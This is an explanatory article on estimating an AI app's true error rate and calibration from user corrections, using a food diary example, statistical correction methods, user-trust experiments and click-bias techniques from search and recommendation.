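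The correction depends heavily on the few cancers that turn up after a normal scan. Cronin and Vickers calculate that the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% if there had been one such cancer instead of five. The correction also assumes that, among people with the same scan result, chance decided who had a biopsy. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers can't test this kind of assumption with their data, because some of the reasons people were given the confirming test may not have been recorded.

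In a product, stated confidence corresponds to the scan, and the user's inspection corresponds to the biopsy. Hospital records include biopsies that found nothing, but the diary doesn't record when a user checks an entry and finds it correct, so an auditor can't apply the Begg-Greenes correction to an ordinary log. A "confirm" button would record some of these checks, although people might press it without looking.

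Even a complete record of inspections might not be enough. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines cases in which a human decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lending company that had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved, so it couldn't tell whether the applicants they had refused would have repaid. The officers may also have relied on impressions they never wrote down, so a refused applicant could differ from an approved one with an identical file.

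Users of a food diary have unrecorded information of this kind. A person who remembers adding butter will check the fat content, while another person with the same photo and the same stated confidence of 90% won't. Adjusting for everything in the log would not remove this difference. Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach, as D'Amour describes it, relies on the decision-makers with the highest acceptance rates, since they leave the fewest outcomes unknown. An auditor could similarly focus on users who seem to review everything they log. These users probably miss fewer errors, but they may also eat different food, so the model's error rates on their entries might not apply to other users.

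### Checking entries at random

An auditor can avoid the problem by having experts check random samples of both corrected and untouched entries. The experts should assess the app's original entry without knowing its stated confidence or whether the user changed it.

Auditors should also apply the same standard to corrected and untouched entries. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a quick test for elbow fractures in which doctors planned X-rays for patients with a positive result and telephoned most of the others a week or so later. A phone call and an X-ray don't detect the same fractures, so combining their results distorted the test's apparent accuracy. An auditor would make a similar mistake by counting every user correction as an error and sending only the untouched entries to a dietitian, because users and the dietitian may differ in how large a discrepancy they accept.

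Say users correct 4% of the entries marked 90%. Experts find that 75% of the corrected entries they check were wrong, as were 8% of the untouched ones. The error rate is then

0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.08 = 0.107

The error rate of 10.7% is close to the 10% that a stated confidence of 90% implies. If the 4% correction rate had been treated as the error rate, the app would have seemed underconfident. The checks also provide the two unknown rates in the correction-rate equation. Users corrected 28% of the wrong entries (the detection rate, 3.0/10.7) and changed about 1% of the right ones.

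The precision depends on how many entries the experts check in each group. With 200 corrected and 500 untouched entries, the standard error is

√(0.04² × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200 + 0.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500) = 0.012

or about 1.2 percentage points. Checking 700 entries at random and ignoring the corrections would be just as precise. The auditor has wasted effort on the corrected entries, which make up only 4% of the total. The best split is about 44 corrected and 656 untouched entries, and it lowers the standard error to 1.05 points. Purely random checking would need about 865 entries to match that, so the corrections save a fifth of the work at most.

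They save so little because most errors, about 77 of the 107 in every 1,000 entries, are in entries that nobody corrected. Only one in twelve of those entries is wrong, and the corrections don't show which ones. Even if the auditor knew the exact error rate of the corrected entries and used all 700 checks on the others, the standard error would still be 0.98 points.

Corrections from attentive users would be more useful. If users caught 90% of the errors and still changed only 1% of the right entries, about 120 well-divided checks would give as precise an estimate as 700 random ones. But those checks would find, on average, only one error among the untouched entries, so one more or less would change the estimate a great deal. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in the Begg-Greenes correction.

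The best split depends on the error rates that the checks are supposed to measure, so the auditor won't know it in advance. A small first round can provide rough values. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar adaptive method for dividing the human labels used to correct an AI judge.

A calibration audit needs such an estimate at every confidence level, so three levels with 700 checks each would require 2,100 checks. If about 20% of the entries were wrong, the difference between two levels' error rates would have a standard error of about two percentage points, small enough to detect a gap between error rates of 10% and 30%. But with an AUROC of 0.55, like that of the weaker models in tests with answer keys, the gap would be only six points, with a 95% confidence interval of about four points on either side.

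### Prediction-powered inference

Random checks can be combined with other clues besides corrections. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, starts with a cheap prediction for every item and uses a random sample of expert labels to measure how far off the predictions are on average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, explain it for AI judges, but the prediction can come from anywhere. If an auditor treats each correction as a prediction that the entry was wrong, the estimate is

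error rate = correction rate in the whole log + (share wrong − share corrected) among the checked entries

In a typical random sample from the diary, 10.7% of the entries would be wrong and users would have corrected 4%. The auditor adds the 6.7-point difference to the 4% correction rate in the whole log, which gives an estimated error rate of 10.7%. This estimate is correct on average even if users are careless, because the auditor measures their carelessness in the checked sample. Using corrections that predict errors poorly only makes the estimate less precise.

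A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the predictions:

error rate = share wrong among the checked entries + λ × (correction rate in the whole log − correction rate among the checked entries)

In a large log, the best weight λ is the error rate of corrected entries minus that of untouched entries, here 0.75 − 0.08 = 0.67. If users happened to have corrected 5% of the checked entries, one percentage point more than in the full log, the sample would probably contain too many errors as well. If 12% of the checked entries were wrong, the auditor would lower the estimate by 0.67 × 1 point, to 11.3%. If corrections were unrelated to errors, the best weight would be zero and the method would use only the expert labels.

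Chen and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no predictions and the best weight, this method is as precise in large samples as any estimate that relies on no further assumptions. For the diary, it amounts to averaging the error rates of the corrected and untouched entries, weighted by their shares of the log, as in the calculation that gave 10.7%. With 700 entries drawn at random, the standard error would be about 1.06 percentage points, almost as low as with the best split, so an auditor could draw a simple random sample and use the corrections afterwards.

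The Rogan-Gladen formula is less precise than PPI++ even when its assumptions hold, because it divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false correction rate. When that difference is small, it magnifies random fluctuations. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used 10% of the human votes as labels and an AI judge's verdicts for the rest. The 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

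An auditor could also replace the record of corrections with a model that predicts errors from the size of the edit, the type of dish and the user's history. A good predictor would identify some of the suspicious entries that users left alone, so experts would need to check fewer entries. But the checked entries would still have to be a random sample of the entries being audited. The auditor couldn't rely on labels from volunteers who like reviewing their meals, or on last month's labels if the company had since changed the deployed model.

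### Randomly hiding the confidence

Random checks measure the error and detection rates, but they don't show why detection varies. Displayed confidence might make users less careful, or the app might assign high confidence to entries that users would skip anyway. A company can test whether the display matters by storing the app's confidence for every entry but hiding it from a random half of users.

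*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in a randomly selected set of bail hearings. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge could not see them and about 25% when the judge could. Seeing them did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Because of selective labels, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not measure the judge's error rate with or without the tool, but they could measure the difference between the two rates. Random assignment had made the two sets of cases alike on average, so the unknown part cancelled out.

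The unknown error rate doesn't cancel completely in the food diary. If the app's entries are the same on average whether or not users see the confidence, the difference between the two correction rates at a given level is

r_shown − r_hidden = e × (d_shown − d_hidden) + (1 − e) × (f_shown − f_hidden)

The left side measures the display's effect on how often users correct entries, and requires no expert labels. In the app with meaningless confidence, if users who can't see the confidence detect 45% of errors at both levels, they would correct 17% of the entries in each group. Users who could see it corrected 21.5% of low-confidence entries and 9.5% of high-confidence ones, so the auditor would know that the display had caused the whole gap. For the high-confidence entries, though, the drop from 17% to 9.5% could come from a 30% error rate and a 25-point fall in detection, or from a 15% error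 rate and a 50-point fall. Random checks in both halves would show which explanation was correct.

The company should assign each user to either always see the confidence or never see it, because someone who sees it on Monday's entries may remember on Tuesday that the app usually reports high confidence. The display can also change more than the user's attention. If people who see "50%" take a second photo, the app will produce different entries for the two groups, and the comparison will no longer isolate correction behaviour. An auditor can reduce that problem by counting only each user's first photo of a meal.

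A gap that remains when the confidence is hidden may have causes other than errors. Dishes that are difficult for the app may also be difficult for users, so the diary with error rates of 40% and 5% could produce correction rates of 11% and 8.75% even if nobody saw a confidence percentage. Stakes can also differ between confidence levels. A person with diabetes who calculates insulin doses from the diary has good reason to check a plate of pasta and little reason to check a cucumber, and the app may well be more confident about the cucumber.

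An entry's wording can convey confidence even without a number. "Grilled chicken thigh with basmati rice" sounds more certain than "some kind of meat with rice", so users who don't see the percentage may still guess it. The company could test for this by giving a random half of the entries a neutral wording with the same content. It can't randomly assign how difficult a meal is for the model or why the user logs it, so an auditor who wants to rule out the effects of those factors has to compare entries of the same kind, such as plates of pasta logged by people who count carbohydrates, and have experts check a random sample of them at each confidence level.

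## Experiments on who notices and corrects errors

An auditor can rank confidence levels by their correction rates if users catch the same share of errors at every level. Experimenters can test this assumption because they know which outputs are wrong and can choose how confident each one sounds. They have mostly found that people catch fewer errors when the model sounds sure.

### Assertive and cautious wording

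Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write 1,500 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Using hidden instructions, they told the models to write some texts "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others in a cautious, uncertain tone. Paid online workers then marked whether each text contained various kinds of errors, including factual ones. Because the instructions might have changed the number of real errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

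The workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. According to the workers, the cautious texts had more factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone. According to the researchers, they had fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. An auditor who relied on the workers' reports would have ranked these two groups the wrong way round. (The comparison leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% of texts to 24%.)

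The experiment compares totals, so it doesn't measure detection rates directly. A worker who missed one real error and reported an imaginary one would still have produced the right total, and workers did report imaginary errors. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different request. These should have been about as factual as the rest, but workers marked more factual errors in them, possibly because a bad first impression affected their other judgments. The instructions also changed the texts' content, not just their tone, and the researchers concede that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

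### Hedges and confidence labels

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, changed only the opening words of an AI's answers. They recruited 404 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. One group saw only plain answers. In the other two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group saw no AI answers.

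Since chance decided where the hedges went, hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. And since each question had only two possible answers, anyone who rejected a wrong answer also corrected it. The study therefore gives a detection rate and a false correction rate for each kind of wording:

| Group and wording | Wrong answers that people rejected | Right answers that people rejected | All answers that people rejected |
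|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 32.8% | 5.2% | 15.3% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 16.9% | 29.1% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 43.6% | 7.8% | 20.5% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 10.8% | 26.6% |

(The last column isn't the average of the other two because the estimates come from separate statistical models.)

With the impersonal hedge, hedged and plain answers were wrong equally often, but people rejected almost twice as many hedged answers as plain ones. A company looking at this log would wrongly conclude that the plain answers were much more reliable. The invented diary with meaningless confidence shows the same pattern.

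The difference within the first-person group was smaller and not statistically significant. One reason may be that seeing some hedges made people warier of plain answers too. They rejected 44% of the wrong plain answers, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. A company can avoid any such carry-over by always showing or always hiding the confidence for a given user. These figures are rough because the split into right and wrong answers was an exploratory analysis with only four questions of each kind.

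Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong reply about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or dosing a blood-pressure drug. Most groups also saw high or low confidence indicated by a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a phrase shown with sources.

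People rated the accuracy of replies on a five-point scale. High-confidence replies averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. Right replies also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The displayed confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Warren and colleagues found no sign that high confidence raised ratings more for right replies than for wrong ones.

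Participants then learned whether the reply was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust, while correctness had a very large effect (nearly two standard deviations). This is reassuring only where users find out whether the output is right. In most products nobody tells them, so they keep judging it by how it looks. Participants also gave only opinions, so the experiment can't show how many people would have corrected the reply.

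In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 participants solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each suggestion was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. When right suggestions were labelled high and wrong ones low, the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. When those labels were reversed, it raised accuracy by only 2 points.

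Fregosi and colleagues also looked at people who had solved a puzzle correctly before seeing wrong advice. Their odds-based index would be 1 if people gave up their right answer as often as they kept it. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice had high confidence and 0.14 when it had low confidence, so people mostly kept their answer but gave it up more readily when the AI expressed high confidence. A similar index for people who kept a wrong answer despite right advice was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low. However, everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of these results.

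A chatbot's manner can have a similar effect without any mention of confidence. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people each asked a health chatbot one question and received false information. People found this information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

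### The stages of a correction

To correct an error, a user usually has to suspect it, check it, know or find the right answer, and bother to make the change. The detection rate is the product of the shares of errors that get through each stage. If users suspect 60% of errors, check 70% of those, find the right answer for 80% of the ones they check and then fix 90%, the detection rate is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.30

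If displaying "90%" halved the first share, it would halve the detection rate, even if users did everything else equally well. Some corrections skip a stage, since a user can delete an entry or ask for a new one without knowing the right answer but must know it to make a useful replacement.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. Confidence scores taken from the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78.

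In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers, while hedges made them less confident. The researchers then selected the responses in which the strength of the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. People were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in this subset, so an informative hedge can help them decide which answers to doubt.

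In the survey that accompanied their experiment, Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 American AI users how often they verified chatbots' responses. About 95% did so some of the time, 39 never did and 14 always did. Those who did mostly looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot had given. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common methods.

AI answers can also replace checking that people would otherwise do. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people without AI answers drew on their own web search for 93% of responses, compared with 19% for people who saw plain AI answers. A first-person hedge raised the share of answers for which people searched from 23% to 34%, even though the hedges were random.

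Auditors shouldn't rely on users' own reports of checking. Participants in that study said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

Liao and Sundar tested ways of prompting people to check a chatbot's claims. When they offered a verification button, nearly half of the participants used it. A small warning icon had no effect by itself, and trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button. Where clicking was optional, some of the people who clicked may already have been more suspicious.

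In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI got four questions wrong. On those questions, people without AI answers were right 65% of the time, while people who saw plain AI answers were right only 33% of the time. Many in the second group could presumably have found the right answer without the AI, so they must have failed to suspect the error or to check it properly.

Steyvers and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that were harder for participants, most of whom had no specialist knowledge. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they fixed an error in 33% of cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 39%, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 28%. An auditor who took the user's choice as the truth would have been wrong in two-thirds of these cases.

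The models were wrong on about half of these questions, so people changed roughly 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. That eight-point difference is too small for the Rogan-Gladen formula to give a reliable error rate. Better hedges wouldn't have solved this problem, because in the subset where the hedges matched the model's confidence, people were better at recognising doubtful answers but their own answers were no more accurate.

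People who distrust an AI model's output may still leave it uncorrected. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI answer about research papers to the evidence for it. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations), but how much they relied on its output did not change significantly. One proposed explanation is that several participants had little time and edited little. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance.

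### Novices, people in a hurry and people with little at stake

The evidence about which users drop out is weaker than the evidence about confidence, because most of it comes from interviews and surveys.

Novices are less likely to know the right answer, as the multiple-choice results suggest, and they may also be less suspicious. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 users of an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature whether they trusted its summaries without further checking. Among non-researchers, 43.5% reported high trust, compared with 30.0% of researchers, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) concluded from 192 users' accounts that expertise and earlier experience with AI shape how far people trust it. They also found that people sometimes rely on intuition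 to spot false statements, which might help a novice suspect an error but wouldn't supply the right answer.

People in a hurry seem most likely to drop out at the point of checking or fixing something. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they would probably not check a source's information in a rush because it meant "extra work". The survey supports this only weakly. Respondents averaged 2.92 on a five-point scale, close to neutral, when asked whether fact-checking AI responses takes too much time. None of these studies varied how much time people had, so they don't show how much haste lowers the detection rate.

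People say that the stakes influence whether they check AI information. In the survey, 39% said they double-checked it because the subject was important or high-stakes. For health advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. In the experiment, people rated the drug-dose replies as slightly less accurate than the others, but the confidence display influenced them about as much for drug doses as for gardening. The participants weren't going to take the drug, so the experiment may understate how carefully a patient would read the same reply.

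Like differences in stakes, haste can distort an audit if it is correlated with confidence. If people are in a hurry at breakfast and correct fewer of the app's errors, and the app's confidence is highest for cereal and bananas, high confidence will appear more reliable than it is, even if nobody looks at the percentage.

### Earned and unearned trust

A defender of the audit could reply that users check "90%" entries less often because they have learned from experience that those entries are usually right. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed did use confidence to decide how much to check. Others thought it meant something else, such as the share of the response that was accurate or its agreement with a source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

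The assumption of equal detection can fail even when users are right to trust the model's stated confidence. Suppose that 10% of high-confidence entries and 40% of low-confidence entries are wrong. Users sensibly check the low-confidence entries more, and detect 60% of the errors there but only 30% of those in the high-confidence entries. If they never change correct entries, they will correct 3% of the high-confidence entries and 24% of the low-confidence ones. The correction rates then differ eightfold while the error rates differ fourfold, though the log still ranks the two groups correctly. When users' trust is unjustified, the log can show a difference between two groups that are equally accurate.

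Because Kim and colleagues assigned confidence at random, the system could not have earned participants' trust in its stated confidence. Participants presumably relied on habits from ordinary life, where a person who says "I'm not sure" often has a reason. Their reaction was understandable, but it was a mistake about this system, and they got no feedback from which to learn. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that people found it difficult to detect when an AI's confidence was badly calibrated, although telling them about its calibration helped.

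Experiments also need to examine responses to right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. "Appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the simplest version to 66.9% with the most detailed. But people had only become more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Because most of the advice was right, agreeing more often raised the score without any improvement in judgement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of how well people catch AI errors also measure how well they leave correct output alone.

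The answer key can also make reliance look unjustified. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) examined how 51 people used AI suggestions when labelling medical images. Dropping 23 ambiguous images lowered the measured rate of over-reliance from 15.6% to 11.4%. For five of the remaining images, the original label differed from an independent standard. Switching to the independent labels reclassified 101 cases from over-reliance to appropriate reliance, and 51 cases the other way.

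The most direct way to test whether people's trust in an assistant depends on its track record is to vary that record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser was a chatbot that argued for the right option in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how far participants still went along with it.

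When people learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, consistently accurate chatbots persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate chatbots persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People's trust tended to be high at the beginning and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

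These questions were so hard that students in an earlier trial got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to judge a chatbot by. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did adjust to human advisers without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. Users who know the subject may therefore learn more from experience than these participants did.

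Feedback can also make people distrust confidence for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers. After seeing each answer, participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement and then learned whether they were correct. One group saw reasonable confidence figures throughout. Another saw reasonable figures for ten answers, then five wrong answers with high confidence, then reasonable figures for the last 45.

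The first group quickly learned to use the percentages, bet about seven cents on average and judged 89% of answers correctly. The group that had seen the five confident mistakes bet about five cents and judged 78% correctly, and its bets stayed lower for the rest of the session. Five correct answers given with low confidence did less harm. When Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident mistakes, one had no significant effect on bets, but three did.

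Correction rates at the same confidence level may therefore change even if accuracy doesn't. If a company replaced an overconfident model with a better one, users who remembered the old model's mistakes might keep checking the entries marked 90%. They would then catch a larger share of the new model's errors, and the log could make it appear no better than the old one. New users, who had never seen those mistakes, would be a useful comparison group.

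Users of a food diary app can notice some kinds of errors more easily than others. A user who cooked pork can see at once that the app logged chicken, and after a few weeks may have a fair idea of how far to trust "90%" on the name of a dish. The same user may never find out whether the app's estimate of 600 calories was right. Experience could then justify the user's trust in the percentage for names but not for calories, so an auditor would need to measure separately how often users detect each kind of error.

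## Lessons from clicks and ratings in search and recommendation

Search engines and recommender systems, which suggest things like films or songs, have learned from their users' unprompted reactions for more than twenty years. Their developers want to know what people find relevant, but the logs contain only what people clicked, watched or rated. People can react only to what they notice, which depends on what the system shows them.

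### Preference and confidence in viewing records

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a television show recommender that learned only from viewing records. Someone who hadn't watched a show might have disliked it, never heard of it, or been out that evening. Watching a show didn't necessarily mean liking it either, since a viewer might have left the channel on after another show or fallen asleep.

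They gave each pair of viewer and show two numbers. The preference, p, is 1 if the person watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. The second number, which they call confidence, is

c = 1 + 40 × r

where r is how many times the person watched the show, with part of a viewing counted as a fraction.

| Viewing record | r | Preference p | Confidence c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 |
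| Watched 70% of it once | 0.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Watched it twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |

The system chooses predictions that minimize the sum of c × (p − prediction)², plus a penalty for complicated models. An error about a show that someone watched twice therefore adds 81 times as much to the sum as an equally large error about a show they never watched.

A recommender's "confidence" is the weight it gives to a guess about a viewer, based on the viewer's behaviour, and is unrelated to stated confidence. An auditor could use both measures. Whatever percentage the app displayed, there is better evidence that an entry was right if the user opened it and scrolled through it without correcting it than if the user never opened it.

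Hu and colleagues chose the constant 40 because it gave good results in their experiments. With their weights, inaction counts as weak evidence of dislike, but the weights don't measure how often inaction means dislike. An auditor who wants an error rate needs to know how often users looked at the model's output.

### What searchers look at and what they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first much more, which might be because Google had put the better result first.

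Joachims and colleagues secretly changed the order of Google's results for some of a second group of students. Some saw the top two results swapped, some saw the whole page in reverse, and the rest saw the normal order. Judges separately ranked the results' summaries by how promising they looked. Across the normal and swapped conditions, when the judges preferred the first result to the second, it got 34 of the 36 clicks from students who clicked only one of the two. When they preferred the second, the first still got 15 of 24. The students responded to quality, but they also trusted Google's order, which the researchers call trust bias.

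Clicks also showed a "quality bias". Students who saw the results in reverse order clicked on worse results on average, so a click depends partly on how good the other results look. Users of a bad food diary might similarly get used to accepting mediocre entries.

Clicks were more reliable as comparisons. A searcher who skips the second result and clicks the third has probably seen both and preferred the third. Such inferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time in the first group, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. A diary allows similar comparisons within a meal. If a user corrects the amount of rice but leaves the chicken on the line above unchanged, they have probably seen the chicken too.

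These comparisons have their own bias, though. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that such comparisons can only contradict the displayed order, so a system that learns from them tends to reverse its own ranking. An auditor who studied only meals with at least one correction would also have an unrepresentative sample, because those meals are more likely to contain errors.

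The 2005 experiment also shows how easily a poor signal can seem accurate. One rule Joachims and colleagues tested was that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. If people had always clicked the first result without looking, this rule would still have been right 62.4% of the time, because Google's order was already good. Similarly, if a food app is right 90% of the time, the assumption that untouched entries are right will be correct about 90% of the time, even if no user ever looks at them.

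### Ratings that people choose to give

Explicit ratings require less guesswork than clicks, but people still choose what to rate. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin and colleagues (2007) studied users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio, who normally chose which songs to rate. The researchers surveyed users and asked them to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. These ratings had "markedly different properties" from the ones users had volunteered. Many users also said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

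Statisticians call such ratings missing not at random, because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for everything in the records. Suppose 500 listeners like a song and 500 dislike it. If 40% of those who like it rate it, but only 10% of those who dislike it do, the song will get 200 favourable ratings and 50 unfavourable ones. The ratings will then be 80% favourable, although only 50% of listeners like the song.

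A program that always predicted "likes it" would be right for about 80% of the volunteered ratings and 50% of the random ones. Collecting more volunteered ratings wouldn't reveal this gap. Marlin and Zemel write in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* that nearly all research on recommenders had assumed ratings were missing at random. In a 2009 talk on that work, Marlin explained that the biases in the training and test data cancel out, and recommended testing on ratings of randomly selected items.

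The makers of a food diary app could make this mistake if they trained a program on past corrections to predict which entries are wrong. If users notice when the app logs pork as chicken but not when it leaves out the oil, the program will learn to treat entries for oily dishes as correct. It would seem accurate when tested on other corrections from the same log, because those corrections miss the same errors.

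### Inverse propensity weighting on three results

Clicks have an advantage over ratings, because much of what decides whether a searcher notices a result is its position on the page, which the search engine records. The position-based model, which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, call foundational, assumes that

P(click) = P(searcher looks at that rank) × P(searcher finds the result relevant)

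The chance that a searcher looks is called the propensity. Here are three invented results that a search engine shows to 1,000 people, always in the same order:

| Rank | Propensity | Share who would find it relevant | Clicks | Weight of each click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 100 | 5 | 500 |

The raw clicks put the results in exactly the wrong order. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the propensity at its rank. Only one person in five looks at the third result, so each click there stands for five people who would have clicked if everyone had looked. With propensity p and relevance r, the expected total is

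1,000 × p × r × (1 ÷ p) = 1,000 × r

The propensity cancels, so the weighted clicks give the right answer on average at any rank that people sometimes look at. A rank that nobody looks at has no clicks to weight.

The weights also magnify chance variation. With 1,000 searches, the estimated relevance of the third result has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if everyone looked at it. Analysts often limit this variation by "clipping", which means raising every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. Clipping at 25% would make the third result's estimate steadier, but would lower it from 50% to 40% on average, tying it with the second.

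In simulations by Joachims and colleagues (2016), a ranking program trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved with more data, while one trained on weighted clicks came close to the performance of a program trained on complete, error-free relevance labels. They also tested the weighting method on a live search engine for scientific articles, where the new ranking significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned one.

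The same method would work in the invented diary with meaningless confidence, if users changed only wrong entries. In that diary, 30% of entries are wrong at both confidence levels. Users detect 60% of errors at low confidence and 20% at high confidence, so they would correct 18% of low-confidence entries and 6% of high-confidence ones. Dividing these correction rates by the detection rates gives an error rate of 30% for both.

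### Measuring position bias by exchanging results

The propensities can't be determined from the clicks alone. The 300, 200 and 100 clicks in the example would also fit searchers who look at every result and find the three relevant 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that a widely used type of click model can't separate relevance from position unless the same results, or very similar ones, appear at different ranks. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis add that the leading methods produce only a single best estimate, with no indication of its uncertainty.

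A search engine can create the necessary variation in position by moving results at random. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues (2016) swapped the top result with the one at a random rank from 1 to 21 before showing the page. Because the swaps were random, the results that stayed on top were as relevant on average as those that moved, so any difference in clicks came from position.

In the invented example, the top result gets 300 clicks per 1,000 searches. If it gets 60 when the engine moves it to third place, people are 20% as likely to look at third place as at first (60 ÷ 300). This method gives each rank's propensity relative to the first rank's, which is enough to put results in order. On the live search engine, the lowest relative propensity was about 0.12.

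*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) uses experiments that search companies run anyway, to avoid annoying people by putting the best result in twentieth place. Companies often compare two ranking programs by assigning searches to them at random. When one program puts a document first and the other puts it third, the comparison works like deliberately swapping results. The method requires that both programs get the same mix of searches.

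The maker of a food diary could also show "50%" on some randomly chosen entries that the model had marked 90%. Randomly hiding the confidence would be safer, because false percentages could mislead someone who calculates insulin doses from the diary. A search engine can move a document without changing it, but neither diary experiment would measure how the meal itself affects whether users notice an error.

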